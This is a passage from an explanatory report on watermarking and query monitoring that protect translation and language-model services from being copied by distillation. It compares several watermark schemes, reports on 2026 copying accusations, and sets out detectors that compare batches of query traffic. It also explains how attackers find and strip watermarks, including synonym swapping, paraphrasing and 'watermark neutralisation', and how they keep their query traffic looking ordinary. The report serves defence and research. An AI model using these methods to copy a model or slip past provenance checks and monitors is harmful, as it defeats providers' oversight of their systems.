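| Synonyms, M = 2 | 0.92 | 0.33 | below 10⁻⁸ | 30.1 |

With two substitutes per word, the copy made the victim's choice 92% of the time and scored only 0.2 BLEU less than a copy of an unmarked victim. The 2011 method did much worse. A model can easily learn to write "novel" instead of "new", but it can't learn to write sentences whose hash has many ones, because nothing visible distinguishes them. The 2011 method left a detectable trace only when applied to single words and pairs of words, and Venugopal and colleagues had already found single words unreliable. The comparison is a little unfair to the 2011 method, which was meant to recognise a system's own text rather than a model trained on it.

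The 2011 method did even worse on a larger test. *CATER* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2022) used all 3,003 test sentences and got a p-value below 10⁻² for the single-word version. A real effect should produce stronger evidence with 15 times as many sentences, so the earlier result may have been partly luck. The p-value for the spelling mark fell, as expected, to below 10⁻¹³.

The synonym result depends on surprisingly few words. The paper doesn't give the number, but a hit ratio of 0.92 and a p-value just below 10⁻⁸ are consistent with about 25 marked words (23 matches out of 25, for example), or one for every eight sentences.

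He and colleagues also tested attackers who lacked the victim's training text and instead queried the victim with 250,000 sentences from TED talks or, separately, 2.1 million sentences of legal text. The hit ratios were 0.89 and 0.90, and both p-values were below 10⁻⁹. Starting from a pretrained model didn't remove the mark either. A copy based on mBART had a p-value below 10⁻⁹ and the same BLEU score as one trained on unmarked translations.

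An attacker might also mix stolen translations with human ones. The researchers could still detect the synonym mark when only 10% of the training translations came from the victim, whereas the 2011 method needed more than 20%. For WMT14, 10% is about 450,000 sentences. An attacker who stole fewer might escape detection but would gain less from the victim.

### What the mark does to the text

In one of the paper's examples, the marked model was summarising a news article rather than translating. The article described a "great deal" of variation between individuals, which became an "outstanding deal" in the summary. "Outstanding" can replace "great" in "a great player", but not in this phrase. WordNet lists synonyms regardless of context, and the provider's hash selects the same one every time.

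The paper's translations have similar problems. A disco in Falkenberg begins its "novel season", and a pony and its guide show "estimable cooperation". These phrases are odd, but a reader can work out what they mean. A worse error is in the sentence about the gap between the returns on property and government bonds, where the marked copy wrongly calls the gap "historically eminent" instead of historically high.

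The fall of 0.2 BLEU understates this damage, because BLEU treats harmless and harmful substitutes alike and only about one sentence in eight contains a marked word. But customers notice errors in individual sentences, and a substitute like "eminent" might be unacceptable to someone translating a contract or a financial report. A provider could reduce the damage by checking every list by hand and excluding fixed phrases, but it would then have fewer words to mark and need more text to detect a copy.

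The spelling mark disturbs readers much less, since "colour" and "color" mean the same thing. Mixing British and American spellings in one document can still look careless, though, and an attacker can remove the mark by converting everything to one spelling convention.

### Would an innocent model pass the test?

The p-values depend on the assumption that an innocent model chooses at random from each group, which no translation system does. Nearly every system translates the German "neu" as "new" rather than "novel". If the hash selected "novel", an innocent model will almost never match, so a match is stronger evidence of copying than the p-value indicates. A match on "new" does not show copying, because almost every innocent model will match too.

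Over a long list of equally common words, these errors should roughly cancel out, because the hash keeps the ordinary word about a third of the time when M is 2. The unmarked Transformer that He and colleagues tested had a hit ratio close to chance, so their list seems to have been reasonably balanced for that model. The test also didn't flag an unmarked model based on mBART, which had a p-value above 0.1. But He and colleagues report at most two unmarked models for any task and don't give their exact hit ratios.

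The same assumption exaggerates the benefit of adding substitutes. As M rises from 1 to 5, the paper's p-values fall from below 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻¹⁸, and He and colleagues conclude that larger groups allow a more confident accusation. Much of that drop would occur even if the suspect's behaviour stayed the same. If 23 words out of 25 match, the p-value is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ when M is 1 and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ when M is 5. Adding three unused words to the group for "new" lowers the probability that the test assigns to "new", although an innocent model is just as likely to write it as before.

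Repeated words cause a second problem. The binomial formula treats each occurrence of a word as independent evidence, but a model that writes "new" once will probably write it again. Suppose M is 2, the hash kept "new", and an innocent model's translations contain 20 words from the groups. "New" appears 15 times, and five other adjectives appear once each and don't match. The hit ratio is 0.75 and the p-value is about 0.0003, which looks like strong evidence of theft. If the test counts each different word only once, the model matches on one word out of six, fewer than the two expected by chance.

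This is the fault that Venugopal and colleagues found in single-word hashing, and the lexical watermark is also a single-word method. Later research on watermarks for language models shows how serious it can be. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) tested a watermark that makes a model favour certain secret tokens. An unmarked text of 256 tokens that repeated the same few tokens many times, as a bulleted list does, got a p-value of 10⁻²¹. The paper's remedy is to score each repeated item only once. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) also found more false accusations than the p-values implied, and the same correction largely fixed this.

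Counting each word once would make the lexical watermark's evidence weaker but more trustworthy. If the 25 or so words in the WMT14 test were repeated uses of ten adjectives, and the copy matched on all ten, the p-value would be 2/3¹⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. That is still strong evidence, though the p-value is thousands of times larger than 10⁻⁸. The provider could make up some of the difference by marking more adjectives and testing more sentences.

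### Comparing the suspect with other systems

A better test would measure the probability instead of assuming it. The provider could send the same sentences to systems that have not learned from its translations, such as older public models and models trained only on human translations, and record how often they make each marked choice. If they write "new" 97% of the time, a suspect system's use of "new" is almost no evidence of copying. Chance would be a much less likely explanation for a suspect that always writes "estimable" when the other systems write it only 1% of the time. If three choices this rare were independent, the probability of an unrelated system making all three would be one in a million.

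The provider could also compare the suspect's overall hit ratio with those of the other systems. This method is simple to explain, but it can't support very small p-values. If the suspect scores higher than 99 innocent systems, it is only the most extreme of 100, which gives a p-value of 0.01. The comparison systems should also resemble the suspect, because a model trained on legal text may use formal adjectives more often without having copied anything.

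The provider can also check a suspect without comparing it to other systems. It keeps the suspect's translations fixed, draws thousands of new random choices for the same groups of words, and counts how often these produce as many matches as the real choices. An innocent model has no connection to the real choices, so they should match its translations no better than the random ones do, whatever words it tends to use and however often it repeats itself. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) did something similar for a language-model watermark. It tried many random word lists, counted each distinct word once, and found that false accusations were about as common as its theory predicted. The check is fair only if the provider drew its real choices at random before seeing the suspect's output.

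*ByteMark* (2026), which studies a watermark for language models, warns that running several tests and accepting any positive result raises the rate of false accusations. If a provider changes its secret rules from time to time, as He and colleagues suggest, it might check each suspect against ten old sets of rules, or 1,000 tests for 100 suspects. A simple correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so a p-value of 4.6 in ten million becomes 4.6 in ten thousand.

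### Showing the mark to a court

He and colleagues designed their mark partly for lawsuits. They argue that a judge could understand a list of odd words more easily than the 2011 method's strings of digits. In one of their examples, that method's evidence for a translated sentence is 83 ones against 79 zeros, which is a small difference and would mean little to most people. It is easier to understand that a rival service keeps writing "estimable" for "good". The researchers didn't test this on judges or lawyers. The suspect's lawyers would probably ask how often other systems use the same words. The p-value could also mislead a court, because a p-value of one in a million doesn't mean the chance of innocence is one in a million.

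Even a perfect match shows only that the marked translations were probably in the suspect's training data, not that the suspect queried the service. Honest customers publish machine translations on their websites, where a rival may collect them along with human ones. Venugopal and colleagues found that such pages could supply about half of the training text for some language pairs. Since the lexical watermark was detectable when only 10% of the training data carried it, the provider of a popular service might find its mark in a competitor's system when the competitor had only downloaded web pages. A provider that accused this competitor would be in much the same position as Google in 2011, with good evidence of where the information came from but a dispute over whether taking it was wrong. Account records linking the suspect to many queries would make the case much stronger.

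A provider that explains its word choices in open court also shows every other attacker what to remove. Zhao, Wang and Li (2023), in *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking*, assume instead that a third party, such as a law enforcement agency, examines both models. For the lexical watermark, the third party would need only the provider's secret list and enough of the suspect's translations. It could also confirm that the provider had fixed the list before the accusation.

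## Marks that are harder to find and remove

A lexical watermark works because a copy learns the service's unusual preference for certain words, but an attacker can notice that preference too. They can count the words in the translations they have collected, compare the counts with ordinary English, and look for a common word that is missing while its synonym appears unusually often. The table shows invented figures per million words for a service that always writes "novel" instead of "new".

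| Word | Ordinary English | Service's output | Output ÷ ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| new | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| novel | 20 | 1,220 | 61 |
| large | 300 | 290 | 0.97 |
| house | 250 | 265 | 1.06 |

Once an attacker knows that a watermark replaces "new" with "novel", they only have to change every "novel" back to "new" before training. Researchers testing their own lexical watermark compared word frequencies in the marked text with those in five million web sentences. Among the most common words, the marked ones had changed most in frequency. Differences in subject matter also shift word counts, so an attacker might get a clearer result by comparing two services' translations of the same sentences.

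### Tying the choice to grammar

CATER, which the same team published in 2022, makes the choice of synonym depend on the grammar around the word. In the paper's example, the service writes "area" after a pronoun such as "our" and "region" after a determiner such as "the". Suppose each context occurs 100 times, again with invented counts:

| Preceding word | "area" before marking | "region" before marking | "area" after | "region" after |
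|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 40 | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Determiner | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The word totals are the same before and after marking, so a simple word count does not reveal the mark. The provider knows the rule and can still check whether a suspect model follows it.

To choose the rules, a program minimises

D(Σ P̂(w|c)P(c), Σ P(w|c)P(c)) − (α/|C|) × Σ D(P̂(w|c), P(w|c))

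where the sums run over the contexts c. P(w|c) is the normal probability of word w in a context, P̂(w|c) is its probability under the rule, P(c) is how common the context is, and |C| is the number of contexts. D is the squared distance between two sets of probabilities. The first term measures how much the overall word frequencies change, which should be small. The second measures the change within each context, which should be large, so it has a minus sign. He and colleagues set α, the weight of the second term, to 0.01.

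In the example, the overall frequencies don't change, so the first term is zero. After a pronoun, "area" rises from 0.4 to 1 and "region" falls from 0.6 to 0, which gives a squared distance of 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. The squared distance after a determiner is also 0.72, so the total is −0.005 × 1.44 = −0.0072. Always writing "area" would score about 0.495, which is much worse.

The opposite rule, with "region" after pronouns and "area" after determiners, also keeps the totals equal, but it scores only −0.0032 because it is closer to normal usage. The formula therefore selects the less usual word in each context, which makes a copy easier to recognise but probably makes the translations less natural. In the paper's examples, changing "horror film" to "horror movie" is harmless, but "we share responsibility" becomes "we share obligation".

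### How well CATER hides its rules

An attacker who knows how CATER works could sort the translations by context and look for contexts in which only one of the two synonyms appears. The provider can make this harder by basing each rule on more neighbouring words. CATER's grammar program has 36 part-of-speech labels, so there are 36 possible contexts with one neighbour, 1,296 with two and 46,656 with three.

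He and colleagues prove that with K neighbours, if the attacker has seen the words N times and N is smaller than the number of contexts, at least

36^K − N/(m + 1)

contexts have no more than m examples each. Suppose an attacker has seen "area" and "region" 40,000 times in total and the rules use three neighbours. At least 46,656 − 20,000 = 26,656 contexts then have one example or none. A context with a single example always looks like a fixed rule, so the real rules are hard to pick out from the accidental ones.

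This protection is weaker than it sounds. The figure of 26,656 includes contexts that the attacker never sees, which raise no suspicion. An attacker can also ignore rare contexts and study the common ones, which carry most of the mark. The proof also doesn't apply to the paper's default setting, which uses one neighbour. In that setting, 40,000 examples would average more than 1,100 per context, enough for an attacker to easily notice that a common synonym never appeared.

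Using more neighbours also makes a copy harder to identify. The table shows results for copies of a German–English system trained on WMT14.

| Mark | Copy's BLEU | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | above 0.01 |
| Lexical watermark, synonyms | 30.8 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| CATER, one neighbour | 30.8 | below 10⁻⁷ |
| CATER, two neighbours | 30.9 | below 10⁻⁶ |
| CATER, three neighbours | 30.9 | below 10⁻³ |

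The loss of quality is small in every case. But He and colleagues worry that providers could use weak results to sue innocent competitors, so they suggest that judges require a p-value below 10⁻⁶. The three-neighbour version, which is the hardest to reverse-engineer, fails that standard. The one-neighbour version meets it here, but not when the attacker queries with TED talks, where the paper reports a p-value below 10⁻⁵.

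CATER is also easier to dilute than the lexical watermark. It is detectable only when more than half of the copy's training translations carry it, whereas the lexical watermark was detectable when only a tenth did. However, CATER improves on the lexical watermark's binomial test by estimating an innocent model's chance of a match from the victim's training data.

The researchers also tried ONION, which uses GPT-2's word probabilities to delete words that seem out of place. The p-value rose but stayed below 10⁻⁵, and the copy lost 3.8 BLEU. An attacker could instead swap synonyms at random, which would damage the text less and require no knowledge of the rules.

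### A wave in the probabilities

Zhao and colleagues designed their invisible watermark, GINSEW, to survive that attack. It adds a regular wave to the probabilities with which the service chooses every token, and it uses no list of synonyms.

The provider splits the vocabulary at random into two equal groups. For each source sentence, it uses a secret key to turn the second token into a number t between 0 and 1. It then calculates cos(f × t), where f is a secret frequency. In the paper's case study, f is 16, so the wave completes about two and a half cycles as t goes from 0 to 1.

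At each step of the translation, the provider adds up the probabilities of all the tokens in group 1. It changes this total, Q, to

Q̃ = [Q + ε × (1 + cos(f × t))] / (1 + 2ε)

and gives the remaining probability to group 2. The strength of the mark is ε, which the researchers set to 0.2. If Q is 0.5, it becomes 0.64 at the top of the wave and 0.36 at the bottom. Every token in a group goes up or down by the same factor, so their order within the group stays the same. The service then chooses the translation by beam search as usual.

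A token with a probability of 0.9 is still chosen at the bottom of the wave, so the mark mostly affects choices between tokens with similar probabilities. In the paper's examples, "first of all" becomes "first" and "is not" becomes "isn't". These changes are much less noticeable than replacing "good" with "estimable".

To test a suspect, the provider sends it sentences and works out t for each one from the key. It records how much probability the suspect gives to group 1 at every step, and discards the values of 0.6 or less as too uncertain. In a copy, the remaining values form a faint wave when plotted against t. The provider measures this with a periodogram, a statistical tool that calculates how strongly the data follow a wave of each possible frequency. The suspect's score is

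average strength close to f / average strength at all other frequencies

One copy scored above 20, while a model trained on human translations scored close to 0. Zhao and colleagues treat a score above 5 as a sign of copying. Someone without the key can't calculate t, so they can't see the wave.

### How GINSEW compares with the synonym marks

The researchers trained 20 copies of each marked system, along with 30 innocent models that learned from human translations. They ranked all 50 by each detector's score and measured the ranking with mean average precision, which is 100 if every copy ranks above every innocent model and would be about 44 if the order were random. They then repeated the test after an attack that randomly swapped words within 50 pairs of synonyms.

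| Mark | BLEU, TED talks | Detection | After the attack | BLEU, WMT14 | Detection | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | – | – | 30.8 | – | – |
| Lexical watermark | 33.9 | 100 | 63.1 | 30.5 | 100 | 62.3 |
| CATER | 33.8 | 76.4 | 68.5 | 30.5 | 78.3 | 63.1 |
| GINSEW | 34.2 | 100 | 87.7 | 30.6 | 100 | 86.9 |

Before the attack, GINSEW and the lexical watermark both separated copies from other models perfectly, but GINSEW reduced translation quality less. CATER did worse even before the attack. The attack lowered the BLEU score by about one point and made the two synonym-based marks, CATER and the lexical watermark, unreliable, while GINSEW's detection remained fairly good.

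The attack weakened the other two marks more, since both depend on synonyms. It is unclear why GINSEW's score fell at all. According to the paper, the attacker replaces words in the copy's finished output, which should not affect the probabilities that the detector reads.

Making the copy smaller reduced detection more than substituting random synonyms did. On the TED talks, a copy with two encoder and two decoder layers lowered GINSEW's detection score to 64.4 and scored one BLEU point less than a full-size copy. Zhao and colleagues suspect that small models can't learn such a subtle pattern. As with CATER, detection becomes unreliable when less than half of the copy's training data carries the mark.

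### What a rival would let the provider see

GINSEW's main test needs the suspect model's probabilities, so the third party that Zhao and colleagues imagine would need full access to that model. A commercial rival would have no reason to agree, so the provider would probably need a court order, and would have to seek it without GINSEW's best evidence.

| Detector | What it needs from the suspect | Would a commercial rival expose it? |
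|---|---|---|
| Lexical watermark | Translations | Yes |
| CATER | Translations | Yes |
| GINSEW, main test | Probabilities at every step | Probably only under a court order |
| GINSEW, text-only test | Translations written with random sampling | The text, but probably not in this form |

The text-only test counts how often the suspect's tokens come from group 1. One copy scored 8.35 on it, above the threshold of 5 but well below the 18.3 that a copy scored when the researchers could read its probabilities. The copy in the text-only test chose its tokens at random according to their probabilities, which makes a group appear more often when its probability rises from 0.36 to 0.64. Beam search hides much of this change because it picks the highest-scoring translation however small its lead. Translation services normally use beam search or something similar, so the text-only test might give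 a much weaker result on a real rival's system.

### Removing the marks of language models

Some commercial language models now mark their text. Google built a watermark called SynthID-Text into its Gemini chatbots. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 will support marking at launch. Anthropic says in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that it is doing this to comply with the EU's AI Act. The marks are meant to identify AI-generated text, but an attacker who trained a copy on such a model's translations would also be training on marked text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the mark can appear even when Claude has only translated a person's writing.

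Most language-model watermarks use a secret key and the last few tokens to decide which tokens to favour next. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could remove such watermarks from a copy. They trained a student model, Llama-7b, on 200,000 questions and answers from a watermarked teacher. The table shows their results for the KGW watermark, set so that each choice depended on one preceding token. The quality scores come from MT-Bench, a test of written answers.

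| Student | p-value on 30,000 tokens | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before copying | – | 2.64 |
| Copy, mark left in | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 |
| Training text paraphrased | 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 |
| Training text paraphrased to avoid marked tokens | 0.74 | 2.94 |
| Mark cancelled while the copy writes | 0.012 | 4.02 |

Ordinary paraphrasing weakened the mark but did not remove it. A paraphrasing program that avoided the favoured tokens did remove it, but the student lost more than three quarters of what it had gained from copying. With the last method, which Pan and colleagues call watermark neutralisation, the student kept the whole gain.

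To neutralise the watermark, the attacker compares the student's probabilities before and after copying, across many passages that end in the same token. Changes caused by what the student has learned about a subject vary between passages and mostly average out, but the watermark's effect remains because it favours the same tokens each time. The attacker then reduces the probabilities of those tokens whenever the student generates text. The preparation took 3.6 hours on eight processors, compared with about 32 hours for ordinary paraphrasing.

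This is the strongest evidence that an attacker can remove a mark with little effort, but the removal may be incomplete. The p-value after neutralisation was 0.099 on 10,000 tokens and 0.012 on 30,000. If that trend continued, a provider with more text could still detect the copy. The method also needs a version of the student from before the copying, which an attacker has only if they start from a pretrained translation model rather than train a copy from scratch.

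An attacker who pools several services, as in the attacks on Google and Bing, may unintentionally weaken their marks. Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two teachers, one marked with KGW and the other with SynthID-Text. The p-value for KGW rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁸, and for SynthID-Text from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003. When both teachers used KGW with exactly opposite preferences, the marks cancelled out, though two companies are unlikely to choose opposite keys by accident. Adding more teachers with random keys made detection harder, while the student's quality stayed about the same.

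Making each choice depend on more preceding tokens doesn't solve the problem. When each choice depended on three preceding tokens, Pan and colleagues couldn't detect either watermark in a million tokens of the student's text. As with CATER, a more complicated rule is harder for an attacker to find but also harder for a copy to learn.

### Evidence that marks survive

In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta (2026) report the strongest recent result in the provider's favour. For each of three watermark settings, they trained 1,200 student models of 24 designs on mathematical reasoning from a watermarked teacher. Their detector needs nothing from the suspect model except about a million tokens of its text.

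The detector feeds the suspect's text to a small public model and calculates the training gradient. It does the same with text that the teacher wrote under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. It then removes the directions that the text of unmarked models has in common and compares what is left. If k decoys match the suspect at least as well as the real key does, the p-value is

(1 + k) / 1,000

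The decoy keys serve the same purpose as randomly redrawn word choices in a test for the lexical watermark, so the provider doesn't need to assume anything about the text that innocent models produce.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector caught 79% of students when the watermark depended on the shortest context and 45% when it depended on the longest. An older method that counts favoured tokens caught 29% and 1.3% respectively. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), which studied a different watermark, flagged 79.2% and 81.1% of the texts written by students of two marked teachers, and less than 1.5% of those written by students of unmarked teachers.

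Chang and colleagues also changed the students after copying. Storing the weights at lower precision made almost no difference to detection, and the detector still caught every student at a 5% false-positive rate after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. But ordinary training on unmarked text hid the mark. After more training on general reasoning, the detector caught only 3% of students at the same false-positive rate, even with the shortest context. The same training raised the students' accuracy on maths problems by 4.8 points.

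The mark was still in the weights. A test that uses the student's probabilities found it in 92% of those students, although the researchers gave that test the exact text the students had copied from. *TextSeal* (2026) also needed the student's predictions to show that three watermarks had passed from teacher to student. A provider can run such a test on a model whose weights are public, but not on a rival's private service.

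None of these experiments with language models involved translation, where conditions are worse for the provider. An attacker can continue training a copy on free human translations, which would probably both hide the mark and improve the copy. Some marks are also harder to place in translations. Chang and colleagues studied mainly watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities and hide the pattern in its random choices. When they made the teacher less random by halving its temperature, detection with the longest context fell from 99% to 51% at a 1% false-positive rate. A service that always returns its most probable translation makes no random choices, so it would need a mark that alters the probabilities or the words, which would reduce quality somewhat.

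## Detecting copying from query traffic

A watermark helps a provider only after an attacker has built a copy. A provider can also try to stop the copying as it happens, by monitoring the text that customers send and closing accounts that seem to be collecting training data. Most recent evidence on this defence concerns large language models, whose developers accused rivals in 2026 of harvesting the models' answers on a very large scale. These models also translate, and copying them works much the same way, but the reported campaigns mainly targeted reasoning and coding, and none of the accusations involves a translation service.

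### The campaigns reported in 2026

Google reported a single campaign that sent more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had gone through proxy services that resell access.

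In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including the original three, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table lists the main figures, all of which are Anthropic's own counts except Google's. The last column compares them with the 4.5 million sentences that Wallace and colleagues sent to each service in 2020 to copy its English–German translation.

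| Accused company | Period | Exchanges | Compared with 4.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not named (Google's report) | reported in February | over 100,000 | 0.02× |
| DeepSeek | reported in February | over 150,000 | 0.03× |
| Moonshot | reported in February | over 3.4 million | 0.8× |
| MiniMax | reported in February | over 13 million | 2.9× |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 0.1× |
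| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 34× |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5.1× |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 2.7× |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 0.8× |

Several of these campaigns were larger than the translation attack needed to be. At Alibaba's reported peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, 4.5 million requests would take about a day and a half. The comparison is rough because one exchange with a language model can contain many pages of text, and one translation request can contain many sentences. An attack on a translation service might therefore involve far fewer requests than sentences.

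The counts also depend on which accounts Anthropic has linked to a company. Anthropic had earlier told the US Senate that Alibaba was responsible for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The September figure is five times as high and covers a slightly later period. Either the campaign grew quickly or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

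On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had been extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They advised American companies to look for suspicious accounts and traffic, subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers, and share their findings with one another.

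### Replies and doubts

These remain accusations, and the companies that made them compete with the companies they accuse. The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory "groundless" and a pretext for industrial monopoly. Moonshot declined to comment. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not immediately respond, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had offered no evidence. The ministry also defended distillation as a normal technique that American companies use too. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate but objects to the fraudulent accounts and to copying by competitors without permission.

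Some details in the advisory look wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

In an earlier case, American officials said in July that Moonshot had copied US technology to build its Kimi K3 model. Independent researchers doubted the claim because of the lack of evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

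OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI had found related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. The same article covers a later report, based on anonymous sources, that both DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's newest model. It notes that no independent party has published server logs or account records to support this, and that similar answers don't prove copying. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

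There is better evidence that the general practice is common. In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and The Straits Times published the results in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents describe Chinese companies and universities using American models to produce training data for domestic ones. They don't confirm the fraudulent accounts or Anthropic's counts. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal in itself, although American officials have threatened sanctions where they consider it theft.

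### What gives a campaign away

A single request from a copier usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, as many honest customers do. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It lists the signs of copying as many requests, a narrow range of topics, a repeated structure and links between accounts.

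Links between accounts can be the strongest evidence, because they don't depend on what the requests contain. Anthropic says the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods. For attribution, it also used IP addresses and other request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own systems. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest other signs, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and single subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company.

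The number of requests per account is a weak signal of copying when an attacker has many accounts. At Alibaba's reported peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 each. That is far more than one person would type, but not unusual for a program. Anthropic says that Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, an average of fewer than six a day per account.

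Those requests would also have been hard to recognise by topic because, according to Anthropic, they came from Moonshot's own customers, who thought Moonshot's Kimi model was answering them. Moonshot allegedly passed their questions to Claude, returned Claude's answers and saved some of the exchanges for training. A rival translation company could do the same with its customers' texts, and the victim would then see ordinary documents from ordinary people.

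Query monitoring can also miss copying entirely, because a company can train on translations it has bought or found on the web without sending the service any queries. Anthropic says that the company SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

### From unusual queries to unusual traffic

The best-known early detector is PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues proposed in 2019. It measures how far each new query is from the most similar earlier query by the same customer. In ordinary use, these distances should roughly follow a bell curve. Queries that an attacker generates artificially, for example by making small changes to earlier ones, tend to produce a different pattern. In tests on image classifiers, PRADA detected every attacker with no false alarms.

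PRADA did much worse on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied the original method to queries that other researchers had used to copy language models. It flagged 49.0% of the attackers and 51.6% of the honest users, which is no better than chance. Attackers often send real sentences from Wikipedia or ordinary questions, and the distances between these queries need not be unusual.

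Liu and colleagues therefore compare whole batches of traffic. Their detector takes 1,500 queries at a time, which they call a window. A small language model turns each query into an embedding, here a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the whole text. The detector doesn't use the time of the query, the account or the model's answer. It then compares the window with batches of past traffic that the provider believes to be honest, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

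MMD² = similarity within past traffic + similarity within the window − 2 × similarity between the two

Each term is an average over pairs of queries. A pair's similarity is 1 if the two embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. In an invented example, pairs of past queries have an average similarity of 0.60. If the window contains the same mix of topics, the other two averages will also be about 0.60, and the result will be about 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.60 = 0. If the window comes from an attacker, its queries might have an average similarity of 0.70 with one another but only 0.55 with past traffic, which gives 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.20.

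The provider also needs to know how large a difference can arise by chance. The detector draws two batches of honest queries, calculates MMD² between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. It sets the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of these values, so 5% of them exceed it. It then compares each new window with 20 honest batches, so it needs no examples of attacks, and raises an alarm if the average MMD² is above the threshold.

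That threshold should produce false alarms on about 5% of honest windows, but Liu and colleagues found only 0.3%. This is probably because an average of 20 comparisons varies less than a single comparison, so it crosses the threshold less often. When they used one comparison instead of 20, the rate rose to 5.3%.

### How well the detector worked

Liu and colleagues tested 14 pairings of attack queries and normal queries. The attack queries came from four published methods and included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text from Wikipedia. The normal queries included film reviews, news articles and questions people had typed into a chatbot. They also mixed attack queries with normal ones to imitate traffic from several customers at once. The table compares their detector with a version of PRADA they adapted to the same windows and embeddings.

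| Share of the window from the attacker | MMD detector | Adapted PRADA |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% detected | 18.9% detected |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 77.8% |
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 7.3% |

The drop at 5% follows from the formula. If the attacker supplies a share ρ of the window, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for a pure attack. In the earlier example, a 5% share would reduce 0.20 to 0.20 × 0.05² = 0.0005, which is hard to distinguish from random variation. A larger window reduces that variation. On five of the pairings, the detector caught 1.2% of windows with a 5% attacker share when windows contained 100 queries, and 74.4% when they contained 1,500.

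A more sensitive method, which measured how far queries lay from the centre of normal traffic, raised many more false alarms. It caught 70.5% of windows in which 5% of the queries were attack queries, but it also flagged 14.2% of honest windows.

The detector depends on records of past traffic that contain no attackers' queries. When attackers supplied 5% of the queries in the records, the false alarm rate rose to 62.7%, because windows of honest traffic no longer resembled the records. When they supplied 10%, the detector missed every window in which 10% of the queries were also theirs. A provider that has been under attack for months without knowing it could easily have contaminated records.

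Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who chose queries close to normal traffic while copying a film-review classifier. Detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, but the copy's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%, because the attacker had to give up useful queries to avoid notice. In translation the loss of accuracy might be much smaller, since a copy needs ordinary sentences anyway.

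### Why honest translation customers look like attackers

The experiment did not include translation, and its embedding model was built for English. A translation service would need an embedding model that handles every language it accepts. A bigger problem is that the honest windows were random samples from the same collection as the past traffic, so they resembled it by design.

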